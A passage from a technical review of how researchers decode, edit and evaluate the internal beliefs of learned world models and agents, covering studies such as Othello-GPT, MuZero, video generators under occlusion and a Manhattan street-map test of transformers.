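### Motion outside the built-in velocities

FloWM's five copies cover every velocity in the standard videos. McMillen and Yilmaz next made videos in which each block had a random velocity of up to two cells per step on each axis, which allows 24 different velocities. In these videos, 17% of blocks moved at one of FloWM's built-in velocities, and 16% moved diagonally at one cell per step on both axes. The other 67% moved two cells per step on at least one axis. The table gives the share of out-of-view blocks found.

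| Memory | Built-in velocities | Diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM as released | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, fine-tuned on varied motion | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| FloWM, retrained from scratch on varied motion | 16.8% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Tracker, speeds 0 and 1 allowed | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker, speeds 0, 1 and 2 allowed | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Tracker, any speed allowed | 47.1% | 54.2% | 59.5% |

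The released FloWM almost completely lost the diagonal and fast blocks. The error in its predicted frames was also 23 times as high as on the standard videos, so the problem isn't only in the decoder, which was trained on those videos and might have failed on unfamiliar memories. An accuracy of 89% in the original room is therefore weak evidence that FloWM can follow moving objects in general.

In principle, the mixing layer could make up for the missing velocities. It can move features by one cell, so together with the shift of a moving copy it could move a block two cells per step. Fine-tuning for 20,000 steps halved the frame error on varied motion, but the decoder still found at most 13% of the diagonal and fast blocks. Fine-tuning also doubled the frame error on the standard videos.

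The retrained model did poorly on everything, including the motion that the released model handled well. As a check, McMillen and Yilmaz also retrained FloWM on the standard videos. It didn't reach the published accuracy, so their training procedure may have been weaker than the original. They also did only one run of each model. They conclude that the results don't settle whether the mixing layer can learn additional velocities. Covering all 24 velocities with built-in shifts would take 25 copies of the map, including the stationary one, and they did not train such a model.

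The tracker failed in a similar way when its assumptions were wrong. With only speeds of 0 and 1 allowed on each axis, it could represent diagonal motion but found only 4.9% of the fast blocks, because rounding a speed of 2 down to 1 put its estimate one cell further behind the block at every step. It did much better on fast blocks when its speeds were unrestricted. Allowing a speed of 2 solved the problem, though McMillen and Yilmaz estimated the new set of speeds from training videos with the same kind of motion.

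These experiments cover one artificial environment and one released model. They also compare a learned memory with a tracker whose perception comes from the simulator. To work from images alone, the tracker would have to detect the blocks, estimate their positions and match each sighting to the right block.

### Unseen events in video models

When researchers ask a video generator to show a cat jumping onto a bed, no simulator records where the cat is while the camera points away, so they have to judge from the finished video whether the jump continued.

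In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tested nine models on 225 everyday processes, such as water filling a glass or a pump inflating a tyre. In each prompt, a process started and was then hidden by blocking the camera, switching off the light or turning the camera away and back. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked that the process started and went out of sight. It then judged whether the change continued, whether it was physically plausible and whether the rest of the scene stayed coherent. Veo 3 did best, meeting all three criteria in 8.7% of its videos that passed the first checks. All four models with direct camera control scored 0%.

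In videos from Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the same processes continued 84.6% of the time when they were in full view and 17.4% of the time when they were hidden. (The separate results for the two models give an average of about 15% when hidden, but this discrepancy hardly affects the comparison.) The models could therefore usually depict the process, and hiding it caused most of the failures. In one Veo 3 video, an air mattress stopped deflating when the light went out.

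When judging whether a change had continued, Gemini agreed with human annotators in 79.5% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another in 74.7%. This much disagreement makes the smallest percentages uncertain, but it can't explain a drop from 85% to 17%.

The camera-controlled models tended to freeze the scene while the camera was turned away. When they did keep a process going, they often failed to follow the camera instructions. In one video, the camera followed a rocket upward instead of turning right. Ma and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, because rendered videos with elaborate camera movements usually show static scenes. They also tried VMem, a model with an added memory. When the camera returned, it reproduced the first frame almost perfectly, which is correct for an empty room but wrong if a glass should have filled up in the meantime.

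Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, ran a larger test, WRBench, with 23 models and 9,600 videos. In 2,073 of the videos, the target left the view and returned clearly enough to judge. They conclude that models show a returning object in the same state as when it left the view. For example, a cup that someone should have knocked over comes back upright.

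The scores support this conclusion less clearly than the examples do. Each score is the average probability that a vision-language model gives to favourable answers about the video, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the videos were correct. The table gives the averages by type of event.

| What should happen to the target | State while visible | State after returning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves nor changes | 0.580 | 0.618 |
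| Moves | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| Changes in place | 0.541 | 0.547 |
| Moves and changes | 0.598 | 0.603 |

In every row, scores after the target returns to view are slightly higher than scores while it is visible. They should be lower if models regularly stopped events that were out of view. But the two columns average over different sets of videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate an effect of hiding the target or show that the models kept the events going. Targets that neither moved nor changed also scored about 0.6, so a score near 0.6 isn't evidence that a model froze the event.

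Events that changed something without moving it, such as folding a blanket, lowered the score after returning by about 0.07, while movement raised it by about 0.04. Lu and colleagues suggest that movement gives a model something to track, namely a new location, which a change in place doesn't.

*LiveWorld* (2026) tries to fix the problem by giving a video model a separate function that updates objects while they are out of sight. On WRBench, its score after returning was 0.600, while Gen3C, which redraws scenes from a stored 3D record and has no such function, scored 0.640. Because the score has weaknesses, this comparison doesn't show that updating hidden objects is useless.

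Neither benchmark measures a model's internal state. If the cup returns upright, the model may have kept no record of the knock, kept a record but failed to update it, or updated the record and drawn the cup wrongly. FloWM's decoders could at least show that many unseen blocks were in the right cells of its memory before it drew them.

Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, adds a possible cause outside the model. Software that runs these models often discards their internal state after each request, on the assumption that the model can recompute it. Lin argues that some of that state can't be recomputed, so for an important class of systems it is wrong to blame the model for the loss. If one request turns the camera away and another turns it back, the record of the cup may no longer exist when the model draws the second view. Discarding state between requests can't explain failures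 within a single uninterrupted request.

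## Does the agent use what the reconstruction shows?

A good reconstruction shows that the belief contains certain information, but the rest of the agent may do nothing with it. We need to separate three claims about, say, an enemy's position:

- It is **present** if a decoder can recover it from the frozen belief.
- It is **used by the model** if the world model's predictions depend on it.
- It is **used by the agent** if the agent's choice of actions depends on it.

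Suppose the belief of the agent in the four-cell corridor consists of two numbers, the enemy's cell and the agent's own cell. A decoder can always locate the enemy from this belief. But if the network that predicts the next observation multiplies the enemy's cell by zero, its predictions are the same wherever the enemy is. The policy, which chooses the actions, has its own weights. If it also multiplies the enemy's cell by zero, the agent's actions don't depend on that number either, even though the reconstruction is perfect. With other weights, the predictions could depend on the enemy's cell while the actions don't, or the reverse.

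### Good beliefs and poor decisions

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small gridworld tasks in succession. The world model kept training on stored episodes of all of them. By the end, the agent's score on one earlier task had fallen below the pass mark of 0.6 in all three runs, to between 0.25 and 0.51. Yet the world model's reward predictions separated successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as they had just after the agent learned the task.

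Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using episodes the world model generated. Imitating the best episodes restored the skill in all three runs without new experience of the task, so the world model had kept the information the policy needed. The policy received the belief throughout, so it may have used the information badly rather than not used it at all.

A belief can also contain information in a form that suits a decoder but not a planner. LeWM predicts the belief that each of many candidate plans would lead to, then picks the plan whose predicted belief is closest to the belief for the goal. Suppose a belief stores a block's position in centimetres and the pusher's position in hundredths of a centimetre. A decoder can recover the pusher's position in centimetres by dividing by 100. But distances between such beliefs depend almost entirely on the pusher, so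 the planner would choose plans that put the pusher in the right place, with little regard to where the block ends up.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of LeWM on PushT. Linear decoders worked almost equally well on all four, with R² differing by at most 0.03, but success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. In the original version, ranking random plans by the distance between beliefs only roughly matched ranking them by their true outcomes, with an average rank correlation of 0.28. Versions with added training to predict actions reached 0.41 to 0.42. These correlations explain only part of the difference in success rates, because two versions with nearly equal correlations succeeded in 64.0% and 92.7% of episodes.

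Adding missing information to a belief doesn't reliably improve behaviour either. For the pole-and-cart task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a version of TD-MPC2 that received true velocities along with its camera images. The error of the decoded velocities fell from about 11% to 2%, and predictions ten steps ahead became much more accurate, but the reward hardly changed. In Memory Maze, however, agents that also trained on object positions earned more reward.

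### How to edit a belief

To test whether a network uses some information, we can change that information in the belief and see what else changes. The usual method starts from a linear decoder, which estimates an object's position as

x̂ = w · z + c

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the belief z. The direction of w is the direction in which the decoded position rises fastest. To move the object by δ cells, the experimenter replaces z with

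z′ = z + δ · w / ‖w‖²

For example, if w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖² = 25, and moving the object by one cell means adding (0.12, 0.16) to the belief. The decoded position then rises by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1 cell.

That the decoder now reports the new position is guaranteed by the arithmetic and is not evidence of anything. The test is what happens when the rest of the agent runs on the edited belief:

1. Record the predictions, or the chosen action, from the original belief.
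2. Shift the belief and record them again.
3. Compare the change with what would happen if the object had really moved.
4. Repeat with random shifts of the same length.

If an edit moves the corridor's enemy from cell 3 to cell 4, the agent should predict an empty cell 3 and an enemy in cell 4. Its predictions about anything unrelated to the enemy should stay the same. The random shifts are needed because almost any disturbance to a network changes its output somewhat.

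A decoder's direction can also mix in other information. Suppose the first number in the belief is the enemy's cell plus the brightness of the room, and the second is the brightness alone. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1). Editing the belief along this direction to move the enemy by one cell adds 0.5 to the first number and subtracts 0.5 from the second. The edited belief describes an enemy one cell further along in a darker room, so if the agent's behaviour changes, the darkness may be the reason.

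### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for many later tests of this kind in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. The network never received the board or the rules, so the board was a hidden state that it could only work out from the moves.

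After training on 20 million random games, the network made an illegal move its top prediction only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained only on games that used three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02% on the full test set.

A linear decoder got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% to 29% it got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear decoder with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

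Li and colleagues then edited the network's representation of the board. To change one disc from white to black, for example, they adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear decoder output a black disc on that square. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited information about earlier moves, and they partly restored the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each subsequent layer.

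They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Across another 1,000 edited boards that can't arise in legal play, they averaged 0.06 instead of 2.59. The predictions changed to the moves that the edited board allows, which is strong evidence that the model uses the board. Othello-GPT has no separate policy, so the question of whether an agent uses the board doesn't arise.

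#### What later work revised

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their decoder could have been computing part of the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that a linear decoder works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of as black or white.

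Let m be 1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m · t = 1 and white when m · t = −1. A linear decoder can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it fails to recover colour even if the network stores both perfectly. The first linear decoders failed because the researchers had labelled the discs by colour.

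With the new labels, a simple shift along the decoder's direction is enough to change the predicted moves, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers have found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), seven language models trained on the game learned very similar board features.

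### IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, March 2026) applied decoding and editing to IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that learn from game images. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens, one for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND predicts the next image with a diffusion model. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each of two Atari games, Breakout and Pong, and trained linear and nonlinear decoders on every layer of both models. The table gives the best R² for Breakout, where a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

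| Quantity | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Pong, the R² for the ball was at least 0.97 with either a linear or a nonlinear decoder. Zhang concludes that both models represent the game approximately linearly. This holds for their best layers, but in Breakout, one of DIAMOND's later layers had an R² for the ball of −0.27 with a linear decoder and 0.91 with a nonlinear one.

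The paddle and score are equally easy to decode from the raw image, so the perfect results for them don't show that the models inferred anything. The ball's position is also visible in the image, so the negative values in the last column mean that the decoder failed to extract it.

In the editing test, Zhang shifted the numbers in IRIS's layer 5 during Breakout by a distance α along each decoder's direction. The size of the shift correlated at about 0.97 with the change in the predicted tokens, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the shift. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses the decoded information.

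But this correlation is weak evidence, because almost any direction would produce it. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly as α² in any direction that affects the network's predictions. If the shifts are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measures only how much the predictions changed, whereas Li and colleagues checked whether they changed in the right way. We don't know whether an edit meant to move the ball to the right made IRIS predict a ball further to the right.

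The changes were also small. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. If these figures are in nats, a divergence of 0.002 means that the probability of any one token changed by at most about 3 percentage points on average. Replacing the token for the score and bricks produced a divergence above 1. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle than on the ball, but the same α can change their decoded positions by different amounts, because a shift of length α changes the decoded position by α‖w‖ and ‖w‖ can differ between the two decoders.

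Both games also have little hidden state, because nearly everything is on the screen. The obvious exception is the ball's velocity, which Zhang didn't decode. In Breakout, the ball's horizontal position could already be decoded with an R² of 0.83 from the image encoder that produces IRIS's tokens, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. The edits also tested only predictions, so they can't show whether an agent's actions depend on the decoded positions.

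#### A stricter test of the world model

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) required that an edited belief produce the right future. Their world model uses 192 numbers to represent two discs that move around an arena and collide. They found the directions to edit by comparing beliefs from pairs of episodes that were identical until one disc's velocity changed, rather than by using a decoder. In the example with the darker room, this method would find the direction (1, 0), which moves the enemy without changing the brightness.

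The researchers edited the agent's belief once, had the world model predict 12 steps without observations, and compared the result with a simulation in which the velocity had actually changed. Velocity edits passed this comparison, as well as checks against random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. Position edits failed the checks that only the intended quantity had changed. The world model had been trained on episodes with altered velocities, which may have made the velocity edits easier.

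### Edits that change what an agent does

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues edited an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In one layer of its network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, showed where the cheese was.

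The researchers replaced the contents of these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. The agent's preferred action at a fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The agent therefore uses the cheese's position in these channels. In many mazes, raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers was enough to send the agent towards a chosen spot. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its position.

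*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent has no explicit world model, but linear decoders could predict from its memory which squares it would later enter and where it would push the boxes. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then added the decoders' learned vectors to the agent's memory to make it take the long one. The table gives the share of levels where this worked.

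| Edited layer | Agent's route: decoder's direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: decoder's direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar length often worked about 30% of the time. The decoder's direction had much higher success rates, which shows that the decoded plans affect what the agent does.

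Both agents could see the whole maze or puzzle, so neither experiment tests whether an agent uses information about something out of view. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* comes closer to testing this. It finds small circuits that DreamerV3 uses to store and act on memories, and reports that edits based on these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) took a simpler approach with agents built on language models. When an agent had disregarded an observation, the researchers added a description of the true state to its text input. The decoded belief became correct and the agent succeeded more often. This shows that the agents could act on the right information once they had it, but the added text may have affected their actions in ways other than through the decoded belief.

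### Agents that act well when little can be reconstructed

The agents in Sahni and Isbell's gridworld earned similar rewards whether their reconstructions were good or bad. MuZero plays Go, chess and Atari games at a superhuman level, even though nothing in its training requires it to reconstruct a picture of the game.

MuZero has three networks. One turns the current observation into a vector, the latent state. Another takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. The third takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value, which is the total future reward it expects. MuZero uses them to search through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. For each step k of a predicted sequence, its training loss adds up the errors in these outputs:

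L = Σₖ (policy errorₖ + value errorₖ + reward errorₖ)

No term compares the latent state with the board or screen.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a reason to expect such a model to work. To plan, an agent repeatedly updates its estimate v of each state's value:

v_new(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here π is the policy, r the reward, T the transition function, and γ a number that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy and value function in a given set.

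Suppose the corridor's enemy moves from cell 2 to cell 3, but the agent's model predicts cell 1. If the agent's value is the same with the enemy in either cell, say v = 5, the wrong model gives the same update as the right one. A reconstruction would show the error even though it does the agent no harm. If a new task makes v equal to 2 for cell 1 and 8 for cell 3, the same error changes the update. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left.

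#### What MuZero's latent states contain

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with an added decoder on two board games, Go and Gomoku, and three Atari games. The decoder's gradient also shaped the latent states, so the reconstructions should be at least as good as those from an ordinary MuZero. The reconstructed stones were mostly accurate. In Breakout, however, the ball was missing even before the model rolled the state forward, and in Ms. Pacman the moving objects were unclear.

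The agent still averaged 359 points in Breakout, close to the 383 of a version without the decoder. Because MuZero chooses its moves entirely from latent states, it could hardly have scored so well if they contained no information about the ball. The latent states probably did contain the ball's position and the agent used it, even though the decoder failed to draw it. Guei and colleagues also varied the weight of the decoder's loss. Larger weights generally gave more accurate pictures, but the scores stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend.

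Rolling the latent states forward made the decoded pictures worse, especially for small moving objects in the Atari games. MuZero can tolerate these errors partly because its search averages the values of many predicted states, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In Gomoku, the search considered moves after one side had won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted winner remained accurate for about ten further moves. But scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when the search was increased to thousands of simulated moves, possibly because the errors built up.

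The arrangement of the latent states also reflects what MuZero needs to make decisions. In *MountainCar*, where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, states with similar positions and speeds can have very different values. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) shows that MuZero's latent space tends to group states by value rather than by position and speed.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies it hasn't encountered, so even its values are not always reliable. The learned policy reduces this problem by steering MuZero's search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

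### Understanding or relevance to decisions?

These results bear on a disagreement about what a reconstruction measures. One view is that an accurate internal picture of the world is a sign of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes this view of Othello-GPT, because the network tracks the board position instead of relying on superficial patterns in the moves. The other view, which value equivalence makes precise, is that a model only has to be right about what affects decisions, so an agent loses nothing by leaving out the rest.

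Results from Othello-GPT can't settle which of these views is right, because predicting legal moves requires knowing almost the whole board. MuZero in Breakout is a better test, and there the reconstruction was misleading because it lacked the object the agent most needed. Wang and colleagues found very different success rates at nearly equal decoding scores, which also counts against using those scores to measure competence.

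The weakness of the second view is that "what affects decisions" depends on the task. A model that confuses cells 1 and 3 is good enough only while the two are equally dangerous, and high reward doesn't show what will happen when that changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore require a faithful world model to preserve the full state, so that it can serve any task defined on that state. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* adds that a model should be able to predict what would happen if an object were moved. Edits like Liu and Chen's test this ability directly, while an accurate reconstruction or a high score does not establish it.

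The better standard depends on what we want to know. If we want to explain why an agent retreated from an enemy, only the information it used is relevant, and a reconstruction that shows other information can suggest a wrong explanation. If we want to judge whether the agent could learn a different task, information it doesn't currently use also matters. Nijjer's policies regained a lost skill using only a frozen world model, although the agent's earlier behaviour had given little sign that the knowledge was still there.

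## What can be done without access to the belief or to the true state?

To decode a belief and check the result, researchers need the network's activations and a record of the true state, but they often lack one or the other. If they can't see the activations, as when a company lets outsiders use its model but not inspect it, they have to infer the agent's picture of the world from what it does or says. They have to use a decoder trained elsewhere or rely on human labels when the true state isn't recorded, as on a real mountain path, where no simulator records the height of every stone.

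### A street map drawn from taxi directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reconstructed the street map implied by a transformer's output. They turned records of taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences, each with a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers learned to predict the next item in these sequences and never received the map, so the taxi's current intersection was a hidden state, as the board was for Othello-GPT.

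They trained separate transformers on shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks through the same streets. All three did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

Predicting legal moves can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal.

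They therefore compared whole continuations. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model also gave each turn a probability above 1% after the other route. A single turn at or below 1% counted as a failure. For routes that lead to different places, they listed the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them, and measured how many of these the model accepted after that route and rejected after the other.

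| Training routes | Intersection decoded from activations | Same place recognised | Different places distinguished | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In the last column, each turn the model chose had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn. The two models trained on shortest paths almost never recovered from this, even though a linear decoder could read the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

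The random-walk model's 50% depends heavily on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01%, it recognised the same place in 79% of cases and still distinguished 97% of the continuations. With a threshold of 0.0001%, these figures were 99% and 11%. It never matched the true map on both tests, but it came much closer than the other two models.

#### How the procedure draws the map

To show what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues built a map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk model generated between random pairs of intersections:

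1. Place every real intersection at its true position, without any streets.
2. Follow a route from its start. If the new map already has a street in the stated direction, take it.
3. If it doesn't but the real map does, add the real street.
4. If neither has one, add a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one that lets the route continue for longest.
5. Give up on the route if the intersection has no room for another street, or if the route ends in the wrong place.

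The procedure favors the model because it adds a false street only when no real one fits. The resulting map still looks little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled "northwest" run east, and others would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

About 20% of the routes contained an illegal turn, so the model might have had the right map and made occasional slips in writing out its directions. As a control, the researchers changed a direction at random in the same share of a set of valid routes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, because a single wrong direction does little damage. If a route goes north from intersection A to B and the control changes "north" to "east", the procedure can add one short false street from A to B, and the rest of the route still fits. The model's errors were evidently not isolated slips like these.

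The control doesn't rule out a model that has the right streets but loses track of its position. Suppose the route has reached intersection C, but the model's predictions fit intersection B, a block away. Its next turns may be legal from B but impossible from C, in which case the procedure will draw false streets at C. We can't tell from the output alone whether the map or the position is wrong. The decoder's 99% makes a lost position less likely, but that figure comes from routes like those in training, and the model made more errors on routes between random pairs. The maps were also incoherent when the pairs came from the training distribution.

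The output also doesn't imply a single map. The procedure failed on between 1,323 and 1,987 of the 6,400 routes, depending on the limits set for how many streets an intersection could have and how long they could be. Every setting produced an incoherent map, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on these limits, but whether a particular false street appears might.

The same tests on Othello clarify Li and colleagues' finding. When two openings led to the same board, their network trained on random games treated them alike in 98% of cases. A second network, trained on championship games, did so in 0% of cases, although it had done about as well on the usual tests. In both Othello and Manhattan, the model trained on the most varied sequences had the most coherent world model.

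### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

The models trained on shortest paths were nearly perfect at one task but failed when the task changed slightly. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent with sufficiently broad abilities can't have a badly wrong model of its environment. Cifuentes extended their method of inferring transition probabilities from an agent's choices.

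For example, suppose that a push opens a stuck door with probability 0.7 and that the door closes again after each success. The experimenter lets the agent choose between opening the door at most k times in ten pushes and opening it more than k times. The agent signals its choice with its first action. If k is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so an optimal agent chooses it. If k is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so the agent switches. An optimal agent switches at this point only if a push opens the door with probability between about 0.645 and 0.742, so the experimenter can estimate this probability without seeing a push. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

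A real agent will sometimes choose the less likely goal. Suppose it always achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success probability. The error in the estimate p̂ of a transition probability p after N attempts is then at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with N = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.05.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent must also see the complete state and choose its actions without randomness, two requirements that Cifuentes later removed. As in Cifuentes's version, the agent must be competent at every goal up to a certain length, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

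Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, but the environment was tiny and fully visible.

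The method can also underestimate an agent's world model. If the agent has an accurate model but plans badly, its choices won't reveal what the model contains, though a decoder with access to its activations might.

### Putting questions to a language-model agent

Researchers can ask an agent built on a language model what it believes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* did this in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, with agents that sometimes disregarded what they had just observed. For example, an agent might read that there is a knife on the table and then go looking for one.

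The researchers added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. This requires access to the model's output scores but not its activations.

A model may lean towards "yes" because of how the question is worded. To correct for this, the researchers asked the same question q with an empty history ∅ and subtracted the result from the one for the actual history h:

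β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

If "yes" leads by 1.5 with the history and by 2.0 without it, β is −0.5. The model would still answer "yes", but its history has made "no" more likely, so the study counts this as a belief in "no".

The researchers applied the method to 100 cases in which an agent's next thought ignored a new observation. Before the action that led to the observation, the agents leaned neither way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The observation then moved them only slightly towards the right one, and on average they remained wrong. The researchers call this belief inertia.

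The agent couldn't yet know the truth when it answered wrongly before the observation, and if knives are rarely on that table, expecting not to find one was reasonable. The wrong answer afterwards was a mistake, since the text stated the fact. But that result was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected cases in which the agent's next thought was wrong, and in a separate check the answers to their questions matched the next thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". The timing of the wrong answers is more informative, because it suggests that the wrong expectation formed before the observation and then persisted.

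Belief inertia persisted in 95% of the cases when only the last two turns were kept, which suggests that most cases did not occur because the agent overlooked the observation in a long history.

The 96% and 92% figures show that the answers are consistent with the agent's written reasoning, but not that either the answers or the reasoning caused the action. A question can also prompt the model to work out something it wouldn't otherwise have considered, much as a powerful decoder can compute a fact that isn't in the belief.

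As a remedy, the researchers had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they observed, and update a written summary of their surroundings. The success rate of the strongest agent they trained rose from 70.8% to 79.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Anyone can read the reconstruction in the summary, and the agent has to rely on it because it largely replaces the record of earlier observations.

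### A decoder carried from simulation to a real robot

If the activations are available but the true state is not, researchers can train a decoder in simulation and then use it in the real world. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, did this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. (For the real robot hand, a turntable had supplied the true state.)

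They trained a "teacher" in simulation that received the true height of the ground around each foot, the friction and the forces on the robot. They then trained a "student" that received only what the real robot would have: readings from its body and joint sensors, and an unreliable height map from its cameras or laser scanner. A recurrent network combined these into a learned belief. They trained the student to reduce both the squared error between its actions and the teacher's and the squared error between the true state and a decoder's reconstruction of it from the belief.

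The decoder was trained jointly with the controller, so its gradient shaped the belief, and the pictures don't show what a controller trained without the decoder would have stored. But the researchers wanted to inspect this particular controller, and joint training is less of a problem for that.

The simulation also determined what the decoded "height" means. The researchers corrupted the height map during training, for example by shifting whole patches up or down to imitate vegetation and deep snow, but the decoder still had to output the true height. It therefore learned to estimate the level at which the ground would support a foot, which a camera can't measure directly.

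On the real robot, the researchers compared the decoded terrain with the height map in situations designed to mislead the sensors.

| Situation | What the sensors indicated | What the decoder showed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft foam block | A solid step | A step at first, then lower ground once the foot sank in |
| Transparent block | Flat ground | Flat ground until the foot touched the block, then a step |
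| Stairs with the sensors covered | Random noise | A step after a foot hit the first stair |
| Slippery platform | A height map disturbed by the sliding feet | Low friction |

The decoded terrain stayed low after the foot left the foam. The belief had therefore retained information gained from the contact, even though the height map still showed a solid block.

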